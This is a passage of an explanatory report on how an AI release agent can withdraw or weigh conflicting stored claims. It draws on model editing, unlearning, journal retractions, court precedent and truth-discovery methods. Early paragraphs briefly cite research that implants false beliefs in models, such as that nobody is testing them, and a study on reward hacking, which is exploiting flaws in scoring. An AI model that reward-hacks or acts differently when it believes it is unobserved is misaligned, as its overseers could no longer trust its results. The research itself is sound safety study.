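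The method also needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that believes whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact, and tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than models that were each trained on a single fact.

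Their measure counts an answer as a failure if it mentions that the fact came from the prompt. This suits their purpose of testing how a model behaves when it sincerely believes something false, such as that nobody is testing it. A release agent that relies on a note should instead be able to say which note, so that someone can check where the claim came from.

Even a belief that passes such tests may not change behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to stop a model that learns to reward-hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but it did not.

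### Hase's case against the usual standard

All these tests depend on someone knowing what the model should believe after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often nobody does. They describe editing as belief revision, with its old difficulties and some new ones, and list twelve open problems.

Several problems with editing a model's beliefs concern the content of the new beliefs. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and there is no agreed method for choosing the right answer. What follows from a new fact also depends on the model's other beliefs, which benchmark writers rarely check. And an edit usually consists of a prompt and an answer, without a source or any evidence, so the model has no basis for judging how far to trust it. The edit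 "Norland's prime minister is Berg" doesn't show whether Adams, the prime minister according to the model's old belief, has left office (an update) or never held it (a revision).

A language model trained on the writing of millions of people may imitate many authors with different beliefs. If so, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Ordinary training also does not teach a model to revise its beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few training steps on one sentence to cause a rational revision.

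To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and trained a model with 83 million parameters on them. Some properties made others more likely, as a person's school does for occupation. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. If the data mention a particular school n times for a person, out of N mentions of any school and m possible schools, the Bayesian model gives it the probability (n + 1)/(N + m). An edit counts as a given number of extra mentions, such as 1,000. The probability of an occupation is then an average over the possible schools:

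p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school).

Suppose that 10% of people who attended the old school and 60% of people who attended the new one become politicians, and that the person must have attended one of the two. If an edit raises the probability of the new school from 5% to 95%, the probability that the person is a politician should rise from 12.5% to 57.5%.

The language model learned the edited facts perfectly. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. It also assigned different probabilities to a sentence and to the statement that the sentence is true, and the average gap between them grew from 0.40 to 0.52 after the edits.

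The demonstration is clean, but the model was very small and had not learned what "not" and "or" mean even before the edits. The researchers used only one editing method, fine-tuning limited to rank-one changes, and they accept that larger models might do better. However, the larger models in the RippleEdits tests had similar trouble, so the model's small size is probably not the only cause.

Slocum and colleagues settled some of the open consequences in advance by writing detailed descriptions before they generated documents. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can say whether the length of a year changes. This makes the edit clearer, but whoever writes the description still has to choose the consequences. *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether a standard of coherence applies to language models at all, since their training text is incoherent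 and the probability of a next word is not the strength of a belief. If it does not, the Bayesian test may be the wrong test for models. Even then, the release agent's developers would need it to stop publishing L once the licence had changed. Pinter and Elhadad, whose criticism Hase and colleagues discuss, argue that developers should stop treating models as editable stores of facts and look to alternatives such as updating the documents that a model retrieves.

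### Weights and an external store compared

For claims that may have to be withdrawn, the two places differ in these ways:

| Question | Fact edited in the weights | Claim in an external store |
|---|---|---|
| Does the old claim remain? | Perhaps as traces that some prompts bring out, but not as a dated record | Yes, if the store archives it |
| Does anything record its reasons? | No | Yes, if the agent wrote them down |
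| Can someone undo the change? | Yes, with a saved copy of the weights or of the change | Yes, by restoring the old entry |
| Do dependent beliefs follow? | Unreliably | Yes, wherever the store has links for a program to follow |

A developer who has saved a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL can undo it by subtracting it from the weights. The edit consists of only one column and one row, about 8,000 numbers in all. If other edits came later, the subtraction also shifts their values a little, in proportion to the overlap between their keys and the key of the removed edit. Without a saved copy, an auditor may still find signs of the change. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one pattern can help identify which layer was edited. The pattern does not show why the edit was made.

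A team that rents access to a commercial model usually cannot edit its weights. An edit by the provider would reach every customer, so a fact about one team, such as its publishing day, does not belong in the weights.

### When a corrected note contradicts the weights

Suppose the developers choose the external store and add a note that L's licence no longer allows redistribution. The note in the model's prompt now contradicts what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, and early studies disagreed about which source models follow. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares their results. In a 2021 experiment that only swapped a name in a passage, models kept to their trained answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment that gave them fluent, coherent evidence for the new answer, they followed the text 96% of the time. With 50 to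 100 passages in the prompt, models gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

A correction works better when it explains the change than when it only states the new value. For example, "Licence: restricted" is easy to override, whereas "On 3 March L's owners replaced the permissive licence with one that forbids redistribution, and this applies to all versions from 4.0" gives the model a coherent account to follow and a person details to check.

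In the comparison, models also tended to favour text that agreed with their training when the prompt contained evidence on both sides. An outdated note in such a prompt is especially harmful because it supports the outdated fact in the weights. This may have happened in the tests by Poikarayil and colleagues.

Models can also rely too much on the prompt. On tasks that required the model's own knowledge, plausible but conflicting text lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. Simply making models follow notes more closely would make this worse. Models also have no dependable internal switch between the prompt and their own knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work that found that the parts of a model that favour the prompt and those that favour its own knowledge can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly.

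The release agent should not rely on this contest to decide whether to take an action such as publishing. A program can read the licence field in the store and block the release, regardless of the model's draft plan.

### Why unlearning is not retraction

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact from a model altogether, for instance because it is private or dangerous. Machine unlearning is the attempt to do this without training a new model. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual ideal, a model indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten.

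Like a good cascade, retraining a model without a withdrawn document removes whatever rested on that document alone. Suppose a model learned V, the claim that L may be published, from several documents, including the auditor's report. V would survive retraining without the report if the other documents supported it. But retraining takes too much compute to repeat for every withdrawn claim. Practical methods instead adjust the existing weights so that the model does badly on the material to forget and well on the rest, without tracing which other beliefs that material supported.

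Many unlearning methods aim only to stop a model from stating a fact. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, distinguishes these from methods that try to remove the knowledge, and notes that complete and irreversible removal is hard to guarantee. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and, for most of them, recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information by strengthening the internal features that represented it. Language models may behave differently, but the tests show why a model's failure to state a fact is poor evidence that the fact has been removed. If only the output has changed, the model may still use the fact when answering other questions.

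Even completely removing a belief from a model's weights would not amount to retracting it, because removal leaves no record of the withdrawal. Suppose the auditor's report on L turns out to be a forgery. An agent that retracts A, the claim that an outside audit cleared L, keeps a record that it once relied on the report, when it stopped, and why. If someone sends the same report again next month, the agent can recognise and refuse it, whereas a model with the report removed from its weights would treat it as new information.

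## How science and law withdraw claims that others have relied on

When a scientific journal withdraws a paper, it normally leaves the paper online, marks it as retracted and publishes a notice explaining why. Later readers can therefore see that the paper has been withdrawn, whereas unlearning a fact leaves no record in a model. Courts likewise keep overruled decisions in their published reports. By the time a journal or court withdraws a claim, other people have often relied on it in later papers, medical guidelines, contracts or criminal convictions. In science, whatever depended on the claim should in principle be re-examined, but courts often let it stand.

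### Corrections, expressions of concern and retractions

A journal that learns of a problem in a published paper can issue a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction. A correction fixes an error that does not affect the main findings, such as a wrong dose in a table. An expression of concern warns readers of serious doubts that the journal has not yet resolved, and a retraction withdraws the paper.

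The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an organisation of journals and publishers, advises editors to consider retraction when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether through an honest mistake or invented data. Plagiarism, unethical research and manipulated peer review are also grounds. The 2025 version of its guidelines added unverifiable authorship and fraud, for example by a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated studies), according to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article from Retraction Watch, the news site that built the main database of retractions.

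Some grounds for retraction have nothing to do with whether the findings are true. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tallied the reasons given for about 12,650 retractions. Errors or unreliable results were a reason for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised result may be correct, so readers need to know both that a paper was retracted and why.

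Journals decide whether to retract a paper, though authors can request a retraction and outsiders can report problems. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,330 retracted clinical trials in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* and found that journals had initiated 85% of the retractions and authors only 9%. A journal can retract a paper even if its authors object. PLOS One retracted a comparison of 55 treatments for polycystic ovary syndrome although six of its authors disagreed (*Retraction*, 2025).

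Interim notices matter because half of the trials in that study stayed in the literature for more than 21 months before the journal retracted them. COPE encourages editors to publish one, called an expression of concern, when they learn of a credible problem with a paper and cannot resolve it quickly, as Library Learning Space reports. The outcome may be a retraction, a correction or no action. Editors should not wait for a slow university inquiry or for authors who will not cooperate, but COPE set no deadline because cases differ widely.

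Publishers apply these rules very differently. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found no publisher whose practice could serve as the norm. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of computer science research, calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high". The absence of a retraction notice is therefore stronger evidence of a paper's soundness at some publishers than at others.

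### Why a retracted paper stays available

Journals usually keep a retracted paper online with a "Retracted" watermark because other papers go on citing it. Readers of those papers need to see what the retracted paper claimed in order to judge what depended on it, and they need to be able to check the journal's reasons for retracting it. JARCS's *Corrections and Retraction* is a typical policy of this kind. Journals remove the text only in exceptional cases, such as a breach of a patient's privacy. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* criticises the Association for Computing Machinery's non-public archive because outsiders cannot check what it holds.

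A retraction watermark on the journal's website doesn't reach someone who finds the paper through a search engine or opens a copy saved years ago. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, published in 2024 by the National Information Standards Organization, a US standards body, addresses this problem. Under CREC, the publisher puts "RETRACTED:" in front of the paper's title and publishes the notice as a separate record, with its own identifier and a link to the paper. The publisher then sends the new status to Crossref, the registry that holds the identifiers of most papers, and to other services. Indexes and search tools should display the status next to the title.

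Everyone in this chain has to do their part, but NISO's recommendations are all voluntary, so it cannot make them. Enago's *Why Retractions Don't Reach the Papers That Cite Them* cites a comparison of four large indexes that together flagged 49,924 papers as retracted, but all four agreed on only 3% of them. Some of the disagreement must come from coverage, because an index cannot flag a paper it does not list. Agreement is much better within biomedicine. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that PubMed, the main biomedical index, flags 88.8% of the papers it shares with the Retraction Watch database.

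### Citations after a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that papers citing retracted work rarely mention the retraction. They started from all 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, which had 169,434 citations. In the open-access papers whose full text they could search, 13,252 passages cited one of these papers after the calendar year of its retraction. Only 722 of those passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. To find acknowledgements, they searched each passage and the five sentences on either side for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and checked whether the citing paper's references included the retraction notice. They read every match themselves. The citations appeared in much the same parts of a paper before and after the retraction, which suggests that authors went on using the work as before.

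Notorious cases, which get more publicity than most retractions, are an exception. Hsiao and Schneider cite a study of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, which found that 71.7% of citations of the paper between 2011 and 2018 mentioned the retraction.

Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, found 323,756 citations of retracted papers dated after the retraction, a third of all the citations with a usable date. The share falls to 18.7% if counting starts in the second calendar year after the retraction, and rises to 45.0% if the whole year of the retraction is included. The lower figure is fairer to citing authors, whose papers may have been in press when the notice came out.

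Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared retracted papers with others from the same journal and year. The retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before retraction and 0.47 times as many two years after.

A citation is a poor record of dependence because authors often cite a paper only as background. Mohasel Arjomandi followed 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 0.27% of those that cited one already retracted paper, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had roughly three times the odds of being retracted. But more than 99% of the papers that cited retracted work stayed in good standing, and 84% of the retracted papers had cited none. A cascade of withdrawals that followed every citation would therefore mostly remove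 sound papers and miss most of the bad ones.

### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Meta-analyses are a better test, because each one pools the results of several trials into a single estimate and lists the trials it used. Anyone can remove a retracted trial and recalculate the estimate. Xu and colleagues did this for 3,902 meta-analyses from 807 published reviews, after reproducing the original results.

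| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---:|
| The estimated effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

One of the reviews found from 19 trials that patients given the drug droperidol after surgery were 36% more likely to feel sick than patients given granisetron. Sixteen of those trials were later retracted, and the remaining three showed no clear difference. Some other findings lost all their supporting trials. For example, the same review's estimate of how often droperidol causes dizziness was based on eight trials, all of which have now been retracted.

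The table overstates how many conclusions were wrong. A smaller set of trials gives a less certain estimate, so a result can lose significance only because there is less data. In another 2025 study, summarised by GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, significance changed in 18 of 173 meta-analyses (about 10%). Four fifths of the results that Xu and colleagues recalculated kept both their direction and their significance, because enough other trials supported them. Similarly, the release agent can keep claim V after losing K because the audit also supports V.

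Of the 847 affected reviews that Xu and colleagues identified, 324 were published after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Checking each trial's status before publication could have prevented this. The other 523 seemed sound when they were published and needed someone to revisit them later.

Only about 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a study they relied on was retracted, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers* (2023) describes a team that wrote to researchers whose publications were affected by retractions. Just over half replied, and 80% of those were unsure what to do or did not intend to change anything. Some said the publication was too old, or that they had no time to reanalyse the data.

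Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on the 68 reviews whose results had changed most. They did not show that the advice in all of these was wrong, and one guideline had not used the affected result. Doctors may also rely on bad studies that nobody has retracted yet. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, many of them cited in guidelines and patents.

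Journals can choose to retract a paper because it relies on retracted work. When PLOS One retracted a paper in 2025, one reason the editors gave was that it relied on eight retracted works. Someone at the journal had to find those eight references and decide that they mattered.

### Whether AI systems notice retractions

A language model may have been trained on a retracted paper but not on its retraction notice. Gracia matched the titles of retracted papers against peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training models, and estimated that it contains about 12,200 such papers. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

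Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual public attention. The models were given each paper's title and abstract, and in 82% to 88% of cases they wrongly answered that it had not been retracted. They often gave as a reason that the abstract did not mention a retraction, so they seem to have looked for a label in the text instead of recalling what they had learned. When they correctly reported a retraction, they often got the details wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in only about one in a thousand answers on sound papers.

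Tools that can search should do better, but their results are uneven. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tools in the summer of 2025 with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The questions ranged from a general overview of the topic to why the journal had retracted the paper. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools built for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. The scoring was strict, since "controversial" did not count as "retracted", and newer versions may well do better. But *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in October 2026 for trustworthy research on two subjects, it recommended a retracted paper without a warning both times.

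Larger models make good use of clear labels. Gracia showed five models 59 passages of EU law, each in its original and officially corrected wording, and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version carried its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The test was easy, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools, but the result supports putting a claim's status next to its text in the prompt.

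*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on whether they flag the retracted work they cite. The score is 1 − u/c, where c is the number of citations that support a claim and u is the number of those that point to retracted work without a warning. A system with one unflagged retracted paper among 50 citations would score 0.98, even if its main conclusion rested entirely on that paper. A better score would weight each citation by how much depends on it.

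### The continued influence effect

Many researchers who cite a retracted paper have probably never seen the retraction notice. People can also understand and remember a withdrawal and still rely on the withdrawn information when they reason. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

Johnson and Seifert published the best-known experiments on it in 1994. Participants read a series of short reports, one at a time, about a warehouse fire. An early report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in the closet where the fire began. Later reports mentioned explosions and thick, oily smoke. Some participants then read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. Everyone answered questions about what they had read. Some questions were about plain facts, including whether there had been any correction, and others required an inference, such as what could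 have caused the explosions.

Participants who remembered the correction still often blamed the gas cylinders for the explosions. Johnson and Seifert then gave some participants a replacement explanation, evidence of arson, along with the correction. These participants referred to the paint and gas much less often, probably because people build an account in which each event has a cause. A correction alone removes the cause of the explosions without replacing it, so people fall back on the original account, which at least explains them.

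Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) warned participants in advance that people often keep relying on information after it has been withdrawn. The warning reduced this reliance but did not end it. Combining the warning with a replacement explanation worked better, but some reliance remained. In a meta-analysis of 32 studies, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) found that corrections on average removed most, but not all, of the influence of misinformation. Corrections worked less well when they came late or when people had met the false claim several times. Retractions usually come late, after the paper has been cited many times.

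These experiments studied people, and language models may not reason in the same way. But people read the release agent's messages. If the agent tells the team only that it has withdrawn V, somebody may remember that L was cleared and publish it anyway. If the agent also gives the reason, such as the changed licence, the team has something to replace the old belief with. When the agent doesn't know the reason, it should say so rather than make one up.

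### How courts overrule a precedent

A precedent is a court's decision on a legal question that later courts follow in similar cases. Lower courts have to follow the courts above them. A country's highest court can depart from its own precedents, but the United States Supreme Court wants a special justification beyond the belief that the earlier decision was wrong. This keeps the law from changing every time the court's judges change.

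In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court listed the considerations that it weighs:

- how well the earlier decision was reasoned;
- whether lower courts can apply its rule consistently;
- whether it fits with related decisions;
- what has changed since, in the law or in the facts;
- how far people have relied on it.

Reliance counts most in cases about property and contracts, where people have bought land or signed agreements based on the old rule, and less in cases about court procedure. The Court is also more reluctant to overrule its interpretation of a statute than of the Constitution, because Congress can amend a statute if it dislikes the result.

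Only the first of these considerations is about whether the precedent was right. The last would seem very odd at a scientific journal, since nobody defends a false result by pointing out that many later papers have used it.

### Loper Bright and the decisions built on Chevron

In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it had to apply, as long as that reading was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently. Federal courts used this rule in thousands of cases.

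*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court gave little weight to reliance on the old rule. *Chevron* had let agencies change their reading of a statute from one year to the next, so in the Court's view it had never given anyone much stability to rely on.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Court did not "call into question prior cases that relied on the *Chevron* framework". A regulation that a court upheld under *Chevron* remains lawful, and the court's use of *Chevron* is not a sufficient reason to overturn its decision. This applies even to the clean-air regulation in *Chevron* itself.

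In the terms of a truth maintenance system, the earlier decisions stay IN because the law gives each of them a second justification, which is that a court has decided the question. That justification holds even when the court's reasoning fails.

Justice Kagan, dissenting, doubted that this protection would hold, because a judge who wants to overturn an old decision can usually find something to call a special justification. The protection also doesn't cover regulations that no court has reviewed, and a few days later, in *Corner Post*, the Court made it easier for new businesses to challenge old regulations.

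### The Massachusetts drug laboratories

Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 as a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston, where she tested substances that the police had seized. Prosecutors used her certificates to prove that the substances were illegal drugs. She had certified some samples after only looking at them, and had sometimes tampered with samples so that a second test would match her result. She pleaded guilty in 2013.

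This was an undercutting defeater on a very large scale. Most of the samples probably were drugs, but her signature was no longer evidence that they were. Retesting was often impossible because the samples were gone or she might have contaminated them. Many defendants had pleaded guilty because they saw no way to contest a laboratory certificate.

At first the courts reviewed the cases one at a time. In 2014 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled that defendants whose certificates Dookhan had signed did not have to prove that she had misbehaved in their case. Those who had pleaded guilty still had to show that they would probably have gone to trial had they known about her misconduct. Reviewing every case this way would have taken many years, because more than 20,000 people were affected and there were too few lawyers to represent them.

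Civil liberties lawyers asked the court to dismiss all the cases at once. In *Bridgeman v. District Attorney* (2017), the court refused, but it shifted the burden of acting from defendants to prosecutors. Prosecutors had 90 days to list the convictions they were able and willing to prove again without her work, and had to permanently dismiss the rest. That April they dropped more than 21,000 cases and kept a few hundred.

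A second chemist, Sonja Farak, had been taking drugs from the state laboratory in Amherst where she worked, and two state lawyers had withheld evidence of how long this had gone on. In 2018 the court dismissed the cases in which she had signed the certificate. It also dismissed cases from the laboratory's last four years regardless of which chemist had done the test, because Farak had also had access to her colleagues' samples and to the reference drugs they used for comparison. Both decisions were workable because each certificate recorded its provenance, including who had signed it, where and when.

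### When to leave dependent results alone

The court that dismissed the drug cases and the Court that left the *Chevron* decisions standing both had to decide what to do with thousands of conclusions whose basis had failed. The cases differed in who had relied on those conclusions. Companies and agencies that had done nothing wrong had arranged their affairs around regulations that courts had approved. In Massachusetts, the state wanted to keep the convictions, but its own employee had falsified the evidence, and any error harmed the defendants. The questions also differed, because whether a powder is cocaine has a definite answer, while judges can disagree for decades about how to read a statute.

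As a rough rule, checking a dependent result is worthwhile if q(H − D) is greater than C, where q is the chance that the result is wrong, H is the harm of leaving a wrong result in place, D is the disruption of undoing it, and C is the effort of checking.

For the meta-analyses, q is about 0.2 if a wrong result means one whose direction or significance changes. Checking is then worthwhile whenever H − D is more than about five times C. An afternoon's recalculation easily meets that test if the result guides the treatment of patients, and changing a published estimate disrupts very little. Scientists therefore have good reason to reopen dependent results, but most don't, because they would do the work and others would benefit. If an industry has built its factories around a regulation, D may be larger than H, and checking is then not worthwhile even if C is zero. In the drug cases, most samples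 could not be reliably checked, so the choice was between keeping all the doubtful convictions and losing many that were probably correct.

Protecting reliance leaves some wrong results in force and treats people in the same position differently. In 2020 the Supreme Court overruled a decision that had let states convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury. The following year it held that prisoners whose appeals had already ended could not benefit from the change. Two people each convicted by a 10–2 vote could therefore have different rights, depending on how quickly their appeals had moved.

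Reopening a result also hurts people who were right to rely on it, because they lose it along with everyone else. Massachusetts released some people who had sold drugs. The state also had to find and notify tens of thousands of defendants, many of whom had already served their sentences and lost jobs or homes.

The release agent has conclusions of both kinds. If it withdraws V before it has published anything, D is almost zero, so it should recheck V as soon as any support fails. Once it has published L, other teams may have built software on L, and pulling it could break their products. If the security staff revoked K only as a routine replacement, the old release can stay. If someone had stolen K before the release, H may be far larger than D, and the agent should alert the team at once, even though many people have already installed L.

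## Weighing stored claims that conflict

An agent often holds two claims that can't both be true, without the proof of error that a journal or court has when it acts on a claim. Suppose one colleague told the release agent in January that the team publishes on Fridays, and another tells it in June that the team publishes on Tuesdays. The agent can estimate how likely each claim is to be true now. Taking the newest claim (last-write-wins) would be quicker, but the second colleague may be mistaken.

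### Two reports about the publishing day

Suppose the team always publishes on one of these two days, and the agent initially had no reason to think either day more likely. The agent can then weigh the reports in five steps.

1. Check that the claims really conflict, which requires the same matter, the same time and the same scope. If the January colleague meant ordinary releases and the June colleague meant security fixes, both claims can stand. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, describe a store that files each claim about a software project under the thing it describes, the attribute, the branch of the code and the environment, such as production or testing. Only claims that match on all four compete.
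2. Discount each claim for age. The January source is right 90% of the time, and the rate at which publishing days change implies a 30% chance of a switch since then. Friday is the right day now if the source was right and nothing changed, or if the source was wrong and the day then switched. The probability is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.
3. Weigh the new report by the reliability of its source. The June source is right 70% of the time and didn't rely on the January one. It would say Tuesday with probability 0.7 if the day is Tuesday and 0.3 if it is Friday. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Tuesday is 0.34 × 0.7 / (0.34 × 0.7 + 0.66 × 0.3), or about 0.55.
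4. Count copied reports once. If a third colleague, also right 70% of the time, says Tuesday on independent grounds, the probability rises to about 0.74. If that colleague has only read the June message, it stays at 0.55.
5. Compare the remaining doubt with the cost of an error. An agent that acts on Tuesday has a 45% chance of being wrong. If publishing on the wrong day costs 20 and asking the team costs 1, acting without asking has an expected loss of about 9, so the agent should ask.

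Odds make it easier to add further reports. After the discount for age, the odds of Tuesday are 0.34/0.66, or about 0.52, and each independent report from a 70% source multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. An agent that treats copies of the June message as independent does the same multiplication without gaining any evidence:

| Copies counted as separate reports | Apparent probability of Tuesday | Apparent expected loss |
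|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.55 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.5 |

At the fifth copy, the agent stops asking and publishes on Tuesday, with a true chance of error that is still 45%.

Copies do even more harm when there are more possible answers. Suppose the day could be any weekday, and mistakes and switches are equally likely to lead to any of the other four days. After the June message, Tuesday has a probability of 0.48 and Friday 0.36. Counting one copy as independent raises Tuesday to 0.90, because two people who err separately would rarely pick the same one of four wrong days.

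The result also depends on figures the agent can only estimate. If the June source is right 60% of the time instead of 70%, the probability of Tuesday drops to 0.44 and Friday is more likely.

### Estimating how reliable a source is

The best basis for such figures is a record of earlier claims that someone later checked. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes CRT, a program that sits between agents and their shared memory and keeps such a record. CRT counts each source's right and wrong claims separately for each subject, so a good record in coding doesn't help a source on medicine. For high-stakes decisions, it uses a cautious lower bound instead of the plain average. A source that was right in 7 of 10 checked cases has an average of 0.70 but a lower bound of 0.40, so ten checks are too few to show that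 the June source does better than a coin toss.

If nobody has checked the claims, the agent can look at how far the sources agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this for patient records, where several observers may record the same item differently and the true answer is unavailable. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and scores each observer against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to observers who scored higher, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

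Database researchers call this kind of method truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 is right about all six. A majority vote gets Barack Obama's birthplace wrong because the other two sources both say Kenya, and it produces no winner for Mahatma Gandhi's because each source names a different city.

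Repeated scoring can fix this if it uses the odds used for the publishing day. On the five politicians with a majority answer, Source 1 agrees with the majority twice, and Sources 2 and 3 agree four times each. Source 2 therefore supports Hawaii with odds of 4 (0.8/0.2). Source 3 supports Kenya with the same odds, but Source 1 is wrong more often than right, so its support multiplies Kenya's odds by 0.67 and lowers them to 2.67, which puts Hawaii ahead. Source 2 now scores five out of five and Source 3 only three, so Source 2's answer for Gandhi, Porbandar, wins too. The correction depends on the weighting, because a method that added up the accuracies would give Kenya 1.2 and Hawaii 0.8, and would keep repeating the error with the same data.

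Truth discovery also needs several sources that answer many of the same questions. The release agent may have only two colleagues and one question, and a single disagreement can't show which colleague is more reliable. When most sources share a mistake, the method lowers the score of any source that got it right. Researchers have trouble measuring how often this happens. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) notes that complete true answers often don't exist or are out of reach, and that the samples used instead generally cover less than a tenth of the data.

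### Detecting copied evidence

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example in which copying defeats the method completely. Five sources list the employers of five researchers, and only the first source is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth sources copied the third, with a few slips. Together these three outvote the other two, and the majority answer is wrong for three of the five researchers. Scored against that vote, the third and fourth sources look perfect and the first looks right about only two researchers, so a second round of weighting would make things worse.

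Their remedy is to look for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often give the same true answer, but they will rarely make the same mistake independently. Let ε be the chance that an independent answer is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and c the share of its answers that a copier takes from the other source. The odds that one source copies from the other then change as follows:

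- Each true answer they share multiplies the odds by (1 − c) + c/(1 − ε).
- Each false answer they share multiplies the odds by (1 − c) + cn/ε.
- Each question on which they differ multiplies the odds by 1 − c.

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, these factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. Suppose the odds of copying start at 1 to 4 for any pair. The third and fourth sources share two true answers and three false ones, which raises the odds to about 23,000 to 1. The first and second sources share three true answers and differ on two, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 58. Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn requires detecting copying, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two.

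A copier may still check some of what it repeats, so the method counts its agreement as 1 − c of a vote, where c is the probability that it copies. If the third colleague copies 80% of the time, that colleague's agreement counts as 0.2 of a vote and raises the probability of Tuesday from 0.55 to 0.59.

*Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues, reports that copying is common in the databases behind websites, and that accounting for it can make truth discovery ten to a hundred times slower. An agent that records provenance can often avoid searching for copied claims, because it can count two messages that link to the same announcement as one report. Agreement among agents built on the same language model calls for similar caution, since they may all misread the same log in the same way.

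### Merging beliefs and ranking sources

Logicians call a related problem belief merging. They start with several sets of beliefs of equal standing and look for the situation closest to all of them, whereas belief revision gives priority to new information. They often measure distance by counting the points on which a situation differs from each set.

Suppose two colleagues say that the team publishes on Tuesday, in the morning, from London, and a third says Friday, in the afternoon, from Paris. If the agent minimises the total distance from all three accounts, it chooses the first description, with a total of 3 (0 + 0 + 3). If it minimises the largest distance from any one account, it chooses a compromise such as Tuesday, in the morning, from Paris, which differs from each colleague's account in at most two details. Such a compromise may be fair when arranging a meeting, but no colleague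 reported it. Minimising the total suits factual questions better, but a claim can then win because it has been copied, whereas extra copies don't change the largest distance.

Ranking sources by authority avoids the counting, and it works well for matters that a person's word can settle. When the team lead announces that publishing moves to Tuesdays, her announcement changes the publishing day, so the agent doesn't need to estimate how often she is right. It only has to be sure that she said it and that it recorded her words correctly. But authority can't make an invalid signature valid, so for S, the claim that library L is signed with K, the agent should trust a signature check more than the word of the head of security.

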